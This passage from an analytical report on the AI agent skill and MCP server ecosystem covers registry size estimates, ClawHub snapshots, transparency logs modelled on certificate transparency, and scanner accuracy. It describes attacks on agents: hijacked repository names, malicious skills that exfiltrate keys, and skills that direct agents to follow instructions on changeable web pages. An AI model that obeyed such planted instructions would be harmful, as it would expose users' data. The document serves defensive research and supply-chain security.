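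The GitHub search depends less on which skills registries list. It found 136,095 skills, of which 44,512 were copies or already on the combined list of 146,597 from the three registries.

146,597 × 136,095 ÷ 44,512 ≈ 448,000

This is more than twice the first estimate, and it isn't reliable either. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory both point to GitHub, so their lists are still related. The Skills.sh figure also includes unlisted skills that the researchers found in the same repositories as the listed ones.

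Mistakes in counting the overlap also affect the estimate. If SkillsDirectory lists a skill twice, the second copy isn't new and gets counted as overlap with the first list. If 2,000 of the 17,611 were such copies, the first estimate would rise to about 190,600. The researchers also missed a folder containing 13,304 of SkillsDirectory's skills, which could have a larger effect. Had they downloaded it, the estimate would be about 163,000 if all those skills were already on the first list and 322,000 if none were.

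An observatory could still use the method to check its coverage, provided it publishes the results for several pairs of lists and doesn't present any of them as the size of the ecosystem. It would learn more from a list compiled in a different way, such as *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset of 9,200 declarations of MCP servers in software projects' configuration files. If a server appears in these files but in no registry, a registry-based census has missed it. Private servers would still be missing, since the files come from public repositories.

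### One registry in three snapshots

Most of these studies describe a single moment. As late as August 2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) could still claim to be the first study to follow an MCP registry over time, with 89 days of data. The most informative study of skills over time is *After the Party*, for which Xiong and Zhang (2026) copied ClawHub, the skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, on 20 March, 22 June and 14 July 2026.

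ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in the 91 days between the March and June snapshots. Publishers created 63% of the June listings in March and April, and by May new listings had fallen to a fraction of their peak. The July snapshot had 68,096 listings, just 4% more than in June. Someone who had only the March and June totals would have missed this slowdown and might have expected another doubling by September.

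Totals also don't show how many listings have disappeared. Only 31,031 of the June listings dated from before the March snapshot, so about 2,400 of the original 33,399 were gone, while some 34,000 new ones had been added. A researcher who started in June would have missed those 2,400, which may include skills that ClawHub removed for being harmful.

The researchers reconstructed the March figure from the surviving March records and the creation dates of listings still visible in June, because the June crawl had reused the same storage and overwritten most of the March data. They tried four ways of defining a distinct listing, and each gave growth of about 95%. However, Holzbauer and colleagues reported only 18,412 skills on ClawHub on 9 March. March's average of about 850 new listings a day wouldn't close that gap in eleven days. Either mid-March was unusually busy or the two counts include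 different things, and an intact March snapshot would have shown which.

Comparing snapshots requires a way to recognise the same listing each time. Xiong and Zhang matched skills by ClawHub's internal identifier rather than by the readable name in the web address. Matching by name would count a renamed skill as one departure and one arrival. An observatory needs the identifier to follow a listing and a hash of its content to detect changes, since publishers can silently alter a component without renaming it.

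Xiong and Zhang also tested whether simple metadata could predict which listings would still be visible at the next snapshot. A registry with few reviewers might use such signals to decide what to inspect. They tested seven signals: downloads, stars, having several versions, the number of versions, the number of files, having scripts, and the number of scripts. In the March data, listings that stayed had fewer downloads but scored higher on the other six. In the June data, listings that stayed had more downloads, and three of the other associations had shrunk almost to zero. Among June listings created before the March snapshot, all seven signals were negatively associated with staying visible.

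Age explains part of this. Between June and July, 3.3% of the newer listings disappeared, compared with 1.5% of the older ones. Older skills have also had more time to collect downloads, so a listing can seem to last because of its downloads when the reason is its age. The test is limited because only 1,601 listings disappeared in those three weeks and the snapshots don't show whether the publisher or ClawHub removed them. But a score based on the March pattern would have been wrong by June, so anyone who ranks components this way should retest the ranking at every snapshot.

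The study lost access to two of its sources while it was under way. The public repository of ClawHub's files became inaccessible between March and June, and the registry stopped showing the text of users' comments, leaving only the number of comments. The researchers still had their own copy of the files from 20 March, but when they later wanted people to check the verdicts of automatic scanners, only 276 of 61,990 candidate skills matched that copy exactly. An observatory should therefore save dated copies of files and comments from its first day, and never overwrite an old snapshot.

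### When an entry disappears

Recording which servers disappear can change how a trend is interpreted. Of the 1,000 servers that Wang and colleagues followed, 499 showed evidence of only the older version of MCP in October 2026, and 400 did in November. Because the researchers kept all 1,000 entries in their results, they could see that only 27 of the 499 had added the new version, while 62 had become unreachable. Two separate snapshots would have suggested that about 100 operators had upgraded. Sixteen of the 27 upgraded servers were under one domain, so a single operator may have made most of the upgrades.

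A fixed group like this shows change well but soon stops representing a registry that doubles in two months. An observatory would do best to combine regular full snapshots with fixed groups, drawing a new group every few months while still following the old ones.

According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, other registries may prefer to remove servers marked "deleted" in the official registry. That is sensible for a registry meant to show users what is currently available, but an observatory should keep the entry and note when its status changed.

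Missing data also affects any estimate of harm. Kraishan could obtain code for only 14,353 of the 21,643 servers in the official registry. In 2,548 cases the listed repository no longer existed. A scanner flagged 15.2% of the servers whose code he obtained. He left the rest out of the calculation; counting them as clean would have lowered the figure to 10.1%.

Leaving unread components out is better, but it still assumes that they resemble the rest, and the ClawHub data suggests otherwise. File information was missing for 5.1% of the listings that disappeared between June and July, but for only 0.4% of those that stayed. When Xiong and Zhang can't read a skill, they mark it "unknown" rather than free of risky instructions. An observatory that does the same can publish the share of unknown components beside every estimate of harm, and show how the estimate would change if all of them were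 harmless or all were harmful.

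## Recording every version publicly: lessons from certificate transparency

A component can change between two snapshots, or between a security check and the next time an agent loads it. James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found that one MCP server on an administrator's workstation had run with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks, although nobody had changed its settings. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the settings named one exact release of the server, a practice called pinning, but the server also needed dozens of other packages. For at least one server, the program that started it ignored the project's lock file, which lists exact versions and hashes, and downloaded those packages again from PyPI whenever it rebuilt the installation. On the server with 15 sets of packages, 23 of the 69 packages changed version,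 including a cryptography library and MCP's own development kit. A security check in the first week would have covered different code from what ran in the fifth, even though the server's version number was the same.

Corelight then reviewed 35 servers. The recommended way of installing 23 of them would fetch packages from a public index at every launch, installation or build. JavaScript servers have the same weakness, according to Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP*, because most of them run through a launcher that downloads everything they depend on. Corelight also froze five servers by installing each one once from its lock file, and their packages stayed the same over two weeks and 457 starts. But freezing a server also keeps any flaws in its code, and when the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would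 have fetched that day. Components therefore have to change, and a regulator or lab should want those changes to be visible.

A stranger can also take control of a skill. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory have the user's computer download a skill's files from GitHub. If the owner of a repository renames their GitHub account, GitHub forwards visitors from the old address to the new one, but anyone can then register the old account name. If that person creates a repository with the same name, the old address leads to their files instead. GitHub blocks this only for repositories that have passed a certain number of downloads.

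Holzbauer and colleagues registered abandoned account names and entered the old repository names to see whether GitHub would accept them, without creating the repositories. This is how they found the seven repositories behind 121 skills. Five of them supplied 77 skills on Skills.sh, and the other two supplied 44 on SkillsDirectory. The affected skills on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads. There are probably more such repositories, because the researchers had to register each account by hand and tested only repositories with at least five stars. They kept the account names to stop anyone else from taking them.

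They recommended that registries store and distribute skills themselves, as ClawHub does. This would prevent the takeovers, but users would then have to trust the registry not to replace a file or give one user a different file from everyone else. Browser makers had a similar problem with website certificates, and public logs solved much of it.

### Why forged certificates went unnoticed

When a browser opens a bank's website, it must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank's server presents a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that a certification authority (CA), such as DigiCert, signs the certificate after checking that whoever requested it controls the name. The browser accepts the certificate if the CA that signed it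 is on the browser's list of trusted CAs.

Any CA on the list can sign a certificate for almost any name without the owner's involvement. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The signatures were genuine, so browsers could not detect the fraud by checking them. The names' owners had no list of certificates to check, and a forged certificate might reach only its victims' computers.

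Certificate transparency, first standardised in 2013, records certificates in public transparency logs, where entries can be added but not removed or altered unnoticed. It doesn't stop a certificate authority (CA) from issuing a wrong certificate, but it lets the owner of a domain name find certificates they never asked for.

### The promise and the proof

A CA first sends a near-final copy of the certificate, called a precertificate, to several logs. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) describes this timestamp as a promise to add the certificate to the log within a set time, usually 24 hours. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate, where the browser looks for them.

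An operator could break this promise. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency SCT Auditing* points out that a timestamp is only a signature, so a CA and two log operators could collude to produce a certificate that has its timestamps but never becomes public. Outsiders therefore need a way to check that a certificate is in the log and stays there.

The solution is a Merkle tree, in which every hash above the bottom row is computed from two hashes below it. For a log with four certificates, C1 to C4, and a hash function H:

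h1 = H(C1), h2 = H(C2), h3 = H(C3), h4 = H(C4)

h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)

Changing one letter of C1 would change h1, then h12, then the root, which the operator signs. The standard also puts one marker in front of certificates and another in front of pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.

To prove that C3 is in the log, the operator supplies h4 and h12. The checker computes h3 from the certificate, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get a root. If this root matches the signed root, C3 is in the tree. This is called an inclusion proof, and the checker doesn't need to see the other three certificates.

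A consistency proof shows that an operator has only added entries. When the log holds only C1 and C2, its root is h12. After the log grows to four certificates, the operator supplies h34, and anyone who kept the old root can compute H(h12, h34). If the result matches the new root, the old entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had replaced C1, the new tree would contain a different h12 and the check would fail.

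Proofs stay small because each doubling of the log adds only one level to the tree. A log with 2^20 (1,048,576) entries has 20 levels above the bottom row, so an inclusion proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. All the public certificate logs together hold 127.4 billion entries, according to ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search*. If they were all in one tree, a proof would need 37 hashes, or 1,184 bytes.

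A dishonest operator could still keep two trees and show them to different people. Each tree would pass its own checks, so people in different places have to compare the roots they receive. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* includes a test that logs are "consistent from every point of view". Anyone who holds a signed timestamp can also demand an inclusion proof. If the operator can't provide one, that is evidence of a fault, according to a draft of the newer standard, the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021). (The IETF is the body that writes many internet standards.)

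These proofs show that the log has not been tampered with, but someone still has to check what is in it. Monitors are organisations or programs that copy the logs and search them for certificates that shouldn't exist. Cloudflare, for example, runs one that alerts its customers to certificates issued for their domain names.

### Browsers that refuse unlogged certificates

CAs had little reason to publish their mistakes until browsers required it. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two timestamps for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one, issued by at least two independent log operators. Chrome rejects publicly trusted certificates that lack them. Mozilla has a similar rule for Firefox and recognises the logs on Chrome's list, so it does not have to vet operators separately.

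A CA that doesn't log its certificates is therefore selling certificates that don't work. Honest CAs can also issue certificates that browsers reject by mistake. agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (December 2025) reported that 16 CAs had issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected, because the CAs had mishandled a switch to new logs. Chrome stops enforcing the rule if its copy of the log list is more than 70 days old, because a browser that has missed updates might otherwise reject good certificates when it doesn't recognise a new log.

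### What the logs caught and what people missed

In 2015 Symantec, then a major CA, admitted issuing 23 test certificates for names belonging to five organisations, including Google, without their knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) recounts that Google found several more in the logs within minutes. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates, covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. In response, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

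Domain owners checking their own names could not have caught the 2,458 certificates, because an unregistered domain has no owner. Someone has to look through the whole log for oddities. In January 2017 someone pointed out more questionable Symantec certificates on a public forum, according to Silicon Republic's *Google finalises plans to distrust Symantec certificates*. eWeek's *Google Threatens to Distrust Symantec SSL TLS Certificates* reported that the inquiry that followed began with 127 certificates and grew to at least 30,000 that might be faulty, a figure Symantec disputed. The Google Chrome team wrote that the known scope had grown with each set of questions it asked Symantec. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in stages during 2018. The logs had given Google examples that Symantec's own audit missed, but Google learned the scale of the problem by questioning the company,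 and it could act because it controlled a browser.

Monitoring worked less well for 1.1.1.1, an internet address where Cloudflare runs a service that translates website names into numeric addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for the address without permission, apparently because its staff entered the wrong addresses in internal tests. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare, which operates both logs and a monitor, didn't notice them for 18 months. Its monitor didn't send alerts about certificates for numeric addresses. The company also had too many certificates for its staff to review by hand, and it had left alerts off for some of its names because it got so many alerts.

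A post on the forum Hacker News raised the matter on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff then misjudged two direct reports before acting on a third message on 3 September. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, began blocking the certificates the same day. The right people responded within hours of learning about the certificates, which anyone could have looked up during the previous year and a half. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

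Cloudflare said it was lucky that the certificates were discovered even this late. Most programs that use its service don't require certificates to be logged. Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android didn't trust Fina by default, so Fina had little reason to follow their rules, but it logged the certificates anyway. An observatory should expect similar weaknesses in a log of components. Important entries may have no readers, and publishers not bound by the logging rule may never log their components.

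### The logs in 2026

Chrome has since closed part of this gap. Until June 2026, a CA could leave a certificate out of the logs if it accepted that the certificate would fail in Chrome. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) now requires every CA that Chrome trusts to log each website precertificate in at least one log before issuing the certificate. On 1 June, DigiCert stopped letting customers opt out of logging, according to its *Logging public TLS SSL certificates in to public CT logs*. The rule still doesn't bind CAs like Fina, which Chrome doesn't trust but other companies' software does.

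The logs have also become cheaper to run. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in the whole of 2013. Its old logs kept certificates in large databases that cost nearly a million dollars a year, and monitors trying to copy everything sometimes overloaded these databases. The new design stores the tree as ordinary files of 256 entries or hashes each. These files never change once they are full, so a web server can send copies without doing any calculation. Aas explains that the operator now adds a certificate to the tree before returning the timestamp, so it no longer has to promise to add the certificate within a day. Chrome has accepted such logs since April 2025. By that November, three operators had such logs on Chrome's list, according to DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*.

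The change has put some of the history at risk. When DigiCert announced that it would shut down several old logs, one user complained that they were too slow to copy before the deadline. Roos (2026, *DigiCert*) replied that the company would keep some of them open for longer and raise the download limit. The proofs in a transparency log can show that nobody has altered it, but they don't keep it online, so an observatory should have its own copy.

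Google now wants to make logging part of issuance. In its planned Merkle Tree Certificates, a CA signs the root of a tree that may cover millions of certificates, and each website presents an inclusion proof instead of a separately signed certificate. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) states that a CA can't issue a certificate under this design without putting it in a public tree. Google's main motive is to save space, because quantum-resistant signatures are large. It was testing the design with Cloudflare in February 2026 and planned to settle the rules for admitting more CAs in 2027.

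### What an entry for a component would hold

A log for agent components would record events such as a publisher releasing a version, an account changing owners, or a registry removing a listing. Each entry could include the date and the name of whoever submitted it.

| | Skill | Server that runs locally | Remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which component | Registry's identifier and version | Package name and version | Web address and stated version |
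| Who released it | Account number or signing identity | Account number or signing identity | Owner of the domain |
| What it contains | Hash of the whole folder | Hashes of the package and its lock file | Nothing an outsider can verify |
| What it offers | Name, description and tools it asks to use | Hash of the tool definitions | Hash of the tool definitions as seen that day |

The lock file deals with the problem Corelight found. A hash of the server's own package would have stayed the same through all 15 sets of packages. If the entry also covers the lock file, a host can install exactly the packages the file lists and refuse any others. When the publisher updates those packages, a new entry appears.

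GitHub gives every account a permanent number, so a stranger who takes over an abandoned name gets a different number. A host could compare the numbers and, if they differ, stop the update until the user approves the new owner.

The log should not contain the files themselves. Holzbauer and colleagues found about a dozen working passwords and access keys in published skills, and a log designed to prevent deletion would keep these public permanently. A separate archive could hold the files, so that some could be removed when necessary, while the log kept their hashes. Researchers could then use a hash to prove that a surviving copy of a removed skill was genuine.

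Cost shouldn't be an obstacle to recording every version publicly. The official MCP registry had about 72,600 version records in August 2026, fewer than one for every million entries in the certificate logs.

### Logs that already exist for software

The closest working model is the checksum database for the programming language Go, which Google has run since 2019. When a developer first downloads a version of a public package for a project, Go's standard tool compares the file's hash with the one in a public log. If nobody has requested that version before, the database fetches the package and records its hash, so the author doesn't have to do anything. If the author later changes the file without changing the version number, the hashes don't match and the tool refuses to install it. Companies can exempt their private packages.

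A Go-style log, which records a version when someone first requests it, would suit skills well because many publishers are hobbyists who wouldn't submit anything to a log. Skills.sh already adds a skill when someone first installs it, and Holzbauer and colleagues compare this to Go. Unlike Go, Skills.sh keeps no copy and goes back to GitHub for each download. A Go-style log would protect the versions it had already recorded, but a stranger who took over a repository could still publish a new version under the old name.

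Sigstore, an open-source project, helps identify who published the new version. A publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a signing certificate that expires within minutes, and a public log records the signature. npm and PyPI support it, and publishers use it to prove which repository and build system produced a package. Many MCP servers are npm or PyPI packages, so their publishers could use this log today. Most skills are folders on GitHub and don't pass through either registry.

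An IETF working group on supply chain integrity, transparency and trust (SCITT) has designed a more general system. Anyone can sign a statement about a file, and a log records the statement and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. The statement could be a scanner's verdict on one version of a skill. If the company behind the scanner later changed its verdict, both statements would remain in the log, and an observatory could study how often verdicts change.

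Recent work on agents has borrowed parts of these systems. OWASP's *MCP04:2025* (2025), security guidance for MCP, advises organisations to ask suppliers for signed statements about their software and to watch for changed hashes. Organisations that do this privately repeat each other's work and can't tell whether they all received the same file. *Right to History* (2026) proposes a Merkle tree of the actions an agent takes on a computer, which could help reconstruct an incident but wouldn't record how the components had changed.

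### Who could require it

Hosts, like browsers, decide what gets loaded. Claude Code or Codex could refuse a skill from a public registry unless it came with an inclusion proof. Registries could submit entries for their publishers, as CAs submit certificates for website owners. This would be much easier than persuading every publisher to take part, since Skills.sh alone lists skills from 7,950 GitHub accounts.

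A sudden ban on unlogged components would break a lot of working software. Chrome extended its logging requirement in stages, and it still lets company administrators make exceptions. A host could first warn users about unlogged components, then refuse those from the large registries, and exempt skills that users write for themselves. Hosts could also share one list of accepted logs, as Firefox and Chrome do.

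Open-source hosts would be harder to cover, because anyone can edit the code and remove the check. But most users don't edit their software, and a rule in the few most popular hosts would give registries a strong reason to comply. The rule would also give power to whoever maintains the list of logs. Google reserves the right to remove a log from Chrome "at any time, and for any reason". A host's maker may also compete with the publishers it would regulate, which matters in choosing who should operate the logs.

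### Where the comparison with certificates fails

A certificate is a fixed file, and the browser checks the same file that the CA logged, but a remote server has no such file. Its "create calendar event" tool could begin copying events to someone else while the tool's description and the server's version number stayed the same. A log can record what observers saw on particular dates, including the tool definitions, and several hosts could compare these records to find out whether the operator shows different tools to different users. The records would not reveal a change in what happens to data after the server receives it.

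Skills have a milder form of the problem. A skill's text may tell the agent to open a web page and follow the instructions there, and the page can change while the skill's hash stays the same. Holzbauer and colleagues found that at least 54% of the skills on ClawHub contain an outside web address. Many of these addresses are probably harmless links to documentation, but a log entry could list them so that an observatory can watch the pages.

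The largest difference is that a domain owner can look at a certificate and usually tell whether they asked for it, while a reader of a component log has no equivalent test for an update from the rightful publisher. The npm package postmark-mcp, which let agents send email, had a series of clean releases before its publisher added a line that secretly copied users' messages to an outside address. The security firm Bishop Fox concluded that a package with a clean history may not stay clean. A log would have shown the malicious release as a new version from the usual publisher, just like the harmless ones before it.

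Proof of origin doesn't show that a version is safe either. According to Anderson (2026), in May 2026 the release system of TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript packages, published 84 malicious versions with valid records of origin, since the versions really had come from that system. After such an attack, a log can help investigators list the affected versions and find the components that included them, but someone first has to examine the code and recognise that it is harmful.

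## Deciding which components are harmful

Any count of harmful components rests on thousands of individual judgements, and scanners get many of them wrong. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which tested six scanners on 1,477 skills, reports one such error. A skill that lets agents use ClawCall, a service that makes phone calls for its users, has to send the service an access key. ClawCall issued that key itself, so the skill is only logging in, but at least one scanner blocked it because thieves also send access keys over the internet.

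### Malicious, vulnerable or merely powerful

A malicious component is one whose publisher means to harm someone, such as the email server postmark-mcp after its last update. A vulnerable component has an honest purpose but contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit. A powerful component works as its publisher intended, but an agent could do damage with it, for instance by deleting the wrong files.

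A registry should remove a malicious component, a publisher should repair a vulnerable one, and a user or employer should decide whether a powerful one is worth the risk. If an observatory combines all three kinds in one figure for "risky" components, a regulator can't tell which of these responses are needed.

Intent is the hardest part to judge. Yang and colleagues have a separate "suspicious" category for skills whose purpose they couldn't determine, such as those with unexplained scrambled code. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe some borderline verdicts from ClawHub's automated review:

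- A skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer passed as clean, although one scanner gave it a risk score of 100. It uses the user's login, but openly and for its stated purpose.
- A remote control for Roku televisions came from a known OpenClaw developer and did its job. The review marked it suspicious because it could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram, which its description didn't make clear.
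- A browser skill got the verdict "malicious" for promoting ways around websites' checks for bots, though the person who installs it may not be the victim.

So even a count of "malicious" verdicts can include tools for abusing other people's websites as well as traps for users.

### Four ways to examine a component

The simplest scanners use rules to search a component's text and code for patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. Some also trace data through a script to see whether something like a password could reach the internet. Three of the four rule-based scanners that Yang and colleagues timed took four seconds or less per skill. But rules match words and commands regardless of their purpose, and one scanner flagged an ordinary JavaScript function as an attempt to run hidden code.

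Antivirus engines compare files with known malware. VirusTotal, which ClawHub uses, collects the results of about 70 engines and services that rate the reputation of web addresses. This works well for programs that attackers have used before but provides little information about whether a skill's written instructions are harmful.

A language model can read those instructions and judge whether they fit the skill's stated purpose. The scanner from the network company Cisco puts the whole skill into one prompt. AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, uses an agent that gathers context, examines the code and then reviews its own findings. Language models help because much of a skill is prose. In one test set that Yang and colleagues used, the harmful behaviour appears as ordinary language. Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious skills in that set with its rules alone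 and 96.8% with a language model added.

Scanning a skill cost between 0.04 cents and 55 cents, depending on the scanner and model. At those prices, one scan of the 65,175 skills that Xiong and Zhang found on ClawHub in June would cost between $26 and about $36,000. More expensive scans were not reliably more accurate. The most accurate combination, a free skill called skill-vetter running on the small open model Qwen3.6, cost about a tenth of a cent per skill.

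The fourth method is to run the component in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no harm, and watch what it does. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 4,287 skills this way, after a search for suspicious patterns had picked them out of 98,380. They planted fake passwords and access keys as bait, ran each skill several times with different requests, and recorded its network connections and changes to files. If a calculator skill sends the fake key to an unknown address, that is much better evidence of harm than a suspicious line of code. However, a sandbox shows only what happens during the test, which was limited to 60 seconds here.

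### Different scanners, different skills

Holzbauer and colleagues compared the security labels on three registries in March 2026. The registries' scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. When the researchers ran Cisco's scanner on both ClawHub and Skills.sh, it flagged 16.7% of skills on the first and 14.0% on the second, so most of the gap between these two registries came from their choice of scanners.

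The scanners also flagged different skills. Five scanners all examined the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh, and at least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner, and only 33 were flagged by all five.

Koc and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set, the 67,453 skills on ClawHub at the end of May. They compared VirusTotal, ClawHub's rule-based scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which combines rules with a language model. At least one of the three flagged 35,600 skills, or 53% of the registry, and all three flagged 468. For 81.9% of the flagged skills, only one scanner had raised a flag.

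ClawHub's final verdicts suggest that counting only the skills flagged by all three scanners would work badly. ClawHub's automated review classified 206 skills as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them, but SkillSpector had flagged only 14, so a rule requiring all three flags would have missed at least 192. Nearly all of the 468 skills that the rule did select would be ones that ClawHub considered suspicious or clean. SkillSpector mainly looks for excessive permissions and undisclosed behaviour, while VirusTotal looks for known malware, so there is little reason to expect their flags to match.

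We can't use these verdicts to settle which scanner is right, because a language model produced nearly all of them, using the three scanners' results as part of its evidence. The researchers also work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which make two of the scanners. They present the verdicts as automated labels rather than established facts, and hope to add human judgements later.

Comparing one scanner's results over time can also mislead. Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal flagged 36% of the 12,213 ClawHub skills for which it had results in March. Koc and colleagues found that by the end of May it flagged 8% of 65,640 skills. The newer skills may have been safer, VirusTotal's engines may have changed their verdicts, or the two studies may have counted different labels as flags. An observatory that plotted only the flag rate would report a large improvement that may not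 have happened.

Scanners that use language models can change their verdicts from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues ran four of them three times each on the same skills. On the hardest set, AI-Infra-Guard's verdict varied between runs for 64% of the skills, and SkillSpector's for 57%. Their overall accuracy changed much less, because errors in one direction roughly offset errors in the other. The number of skills such a scanner flags as harmful may therefore be fairly stable even when its verdict on a particular publisher's skill is close to arbitrary.

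### Checking the flags by hand

MCPZoo (Chen et al.) found that existing scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample checked by hand were correct. Even a correct alert may concern a programming mistake rather than malice, so the 96.89% figure is almost useless for estimating how many servers are malicious.

Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, looked for vulnerable servers. A language model flagged 17,558 possible flaws in some 19,000 repositories, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random sample of 2,287 to a different model, which kept 438. They then checked those 438 themselves and confirmed 93 as flaws an attacker could exploit, about 4% of the sample.

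They estimated that about 770 of the 19,000 repositories were vulnerable by applying this 4% to all of them, but the 4% is a share of reported flaws, not of repositories. Applying it to the 15,000 reported flaws gives about 610 real ones, in fewer than 610 repositories, since one repository can contain several. The true number could also be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 reports that the second model rejected.

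Holzbauer and colleagues checked skills that had been flagged as dangerous against the repositories that contained them. A skill that handles passwords, for example, looks less alarming in a password manager's repository. They took 2,887 of the skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language model had rated as dangerous, and had a model compare each one with the code and documentation in its repository. Only 15 (0.52%) were in repositories that looked suspicious.

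This suggests that most of the flags were false alarms, but it doesn't mean that 0.52% of skills are malicious. The sample left out ClawHub, whose skills have no surrounding repository. The model read at most three code files from each repository, and a harmful skill in a respectable repository would have passed. Two people checked 18 of the repositories and considered them all harmless, but that result is compatible with a true harmful share of up to about 15%.

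The sandbox tests by Liu and colleagues gave stronger evidence. They ran 4,287 skills, and two researchers independently reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously. The reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original 98,380 skills. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them, which Liu and colleagues regard as independent confirmation.

Yang and colleagues later examined the same 157 skills and judged only 95 malicious, 34 benign, and the other 28 either risky or of uncertain intent. The two teams may have interpreted intent differently, but the result weakens the argument that a skill's removal shows it was malicious, since registries may take down a reported skill as a precaution. If Yang and colleagues are right, the share of skills confirmed as malicious falls to 0.10%.

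The count may also be too low. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. That rate across all 4,130 would add nearly 80 malicious skills to the count. Most of the others contained code that never ran within the time limit, so its behaviour remains unknown. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

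One actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, published about 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). If that actor had published twice as many, the count would have risen by about half with no new attackers. A regulator deciding how many investigators to hire needs to know the number of actors as well as the number of skills.

### Measuring a scanner's errors

A scanner can miss harmful components or flag harmless ones, so it needs two scores. Sensitivity is the share of harmful components it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones it does not flag. A scanner that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

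Xiong and Zhang measured both for the three scanners that ClawHub was using. They sampled 180 of the 276 skills that exactly matched their archived copy. Two people with software security experience labelled the skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged 69 of the 180, and Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent all 276.

The reviewers judged whether a skill "warrants human review", for example because of a concern about privacy or money, rather than whether it was malicious. About 24% of the skills that none of the scanners had flagged met this standard.

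| Scanner | Test | What counted as harmful | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's language-model scanner | Xiong and Zhang | Deserves human review | 61.06% | 81.28% |
| ClawHub's rule-based scanner | Xiong and Zhang | Deserves human review | 21.67% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | Xiong and Zhang | Deserves human review | 25.11% | 84.54% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | Yang and colleagues, seven test sets | Malicious | 93.0% | 93.7% |
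| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | Yang and colleagues, an eighth test set | Malicious | About 29% | About 98% |
| Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6 | Yang and colleagues, seven test sets | Malicious | 95.1% | 82.2% |

A tool's score on one test may be a poor guide to its score on the next. Skill-vetter found 93% of the malicious skills in the first seven sets, but only about 29% in a set the researchers had held back. Specificity can vary as much. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) also tested Cisco's scanner with a language model, and found that it flagged 40 of 60 harmless skills, a specificity of 33%. The two studies may have used different models or versions of the scanner, but both used the scanner's own verdict of safe or unsafe.

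*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which combined 13 public sources into a set of 9,740 skills, found a similar trade-off. Models trained to recognise malicious skills caught most of them but flagged many harmless skills of unfamiliar kinds. Ready-made scanners raised fewer false alarms but missed far more malicious skills.

Some false alarms are easy to prevent. Yang and colleagues sorted 2,790 findings that had contributed to false alarms, and 36% concerned access to passwords, keys or local settings, often for an ordinary login like ClawCall's. They then added instructions to skill-vetter based on the errors they had seen. With GPT-5.4, its false alarms on one set of 150 harmless skills fell from about 66 to 9, and it also missed fewer malicious skills. The improvement was smaller or absent with some other models and test sets, so anyone who changes a scanner's instructions has to measure its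 errors again.

### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

Suppose that 0.5% of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June were harmful, and that ClawHub's language-model scanner made errors at the rates in the table.

Harmful skills: 65,175 × 0.5% ≈ 326

Harmful skills flagged: 326 × 61.06% ≈ 199

Harmless skills flagged: 64,849 × (100% − 81.28%) ≈ 12,140

Share of flags that are right: 199 ÷ (199 + 12,140) ≈ 1.6%

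In the audit by Xiong and Zhang, 67% of the same scanner's flags were right. The result differs because the problem was more common in that sample. Their published rates imply that about 39% of the 276 skills deserved review, which left far fewer harmless skills to cause false alarms. A vendor can truthfully advertise a high share of correct flags from a test set full of malware even if nearly every flag its customers see in a real registry is wrong.

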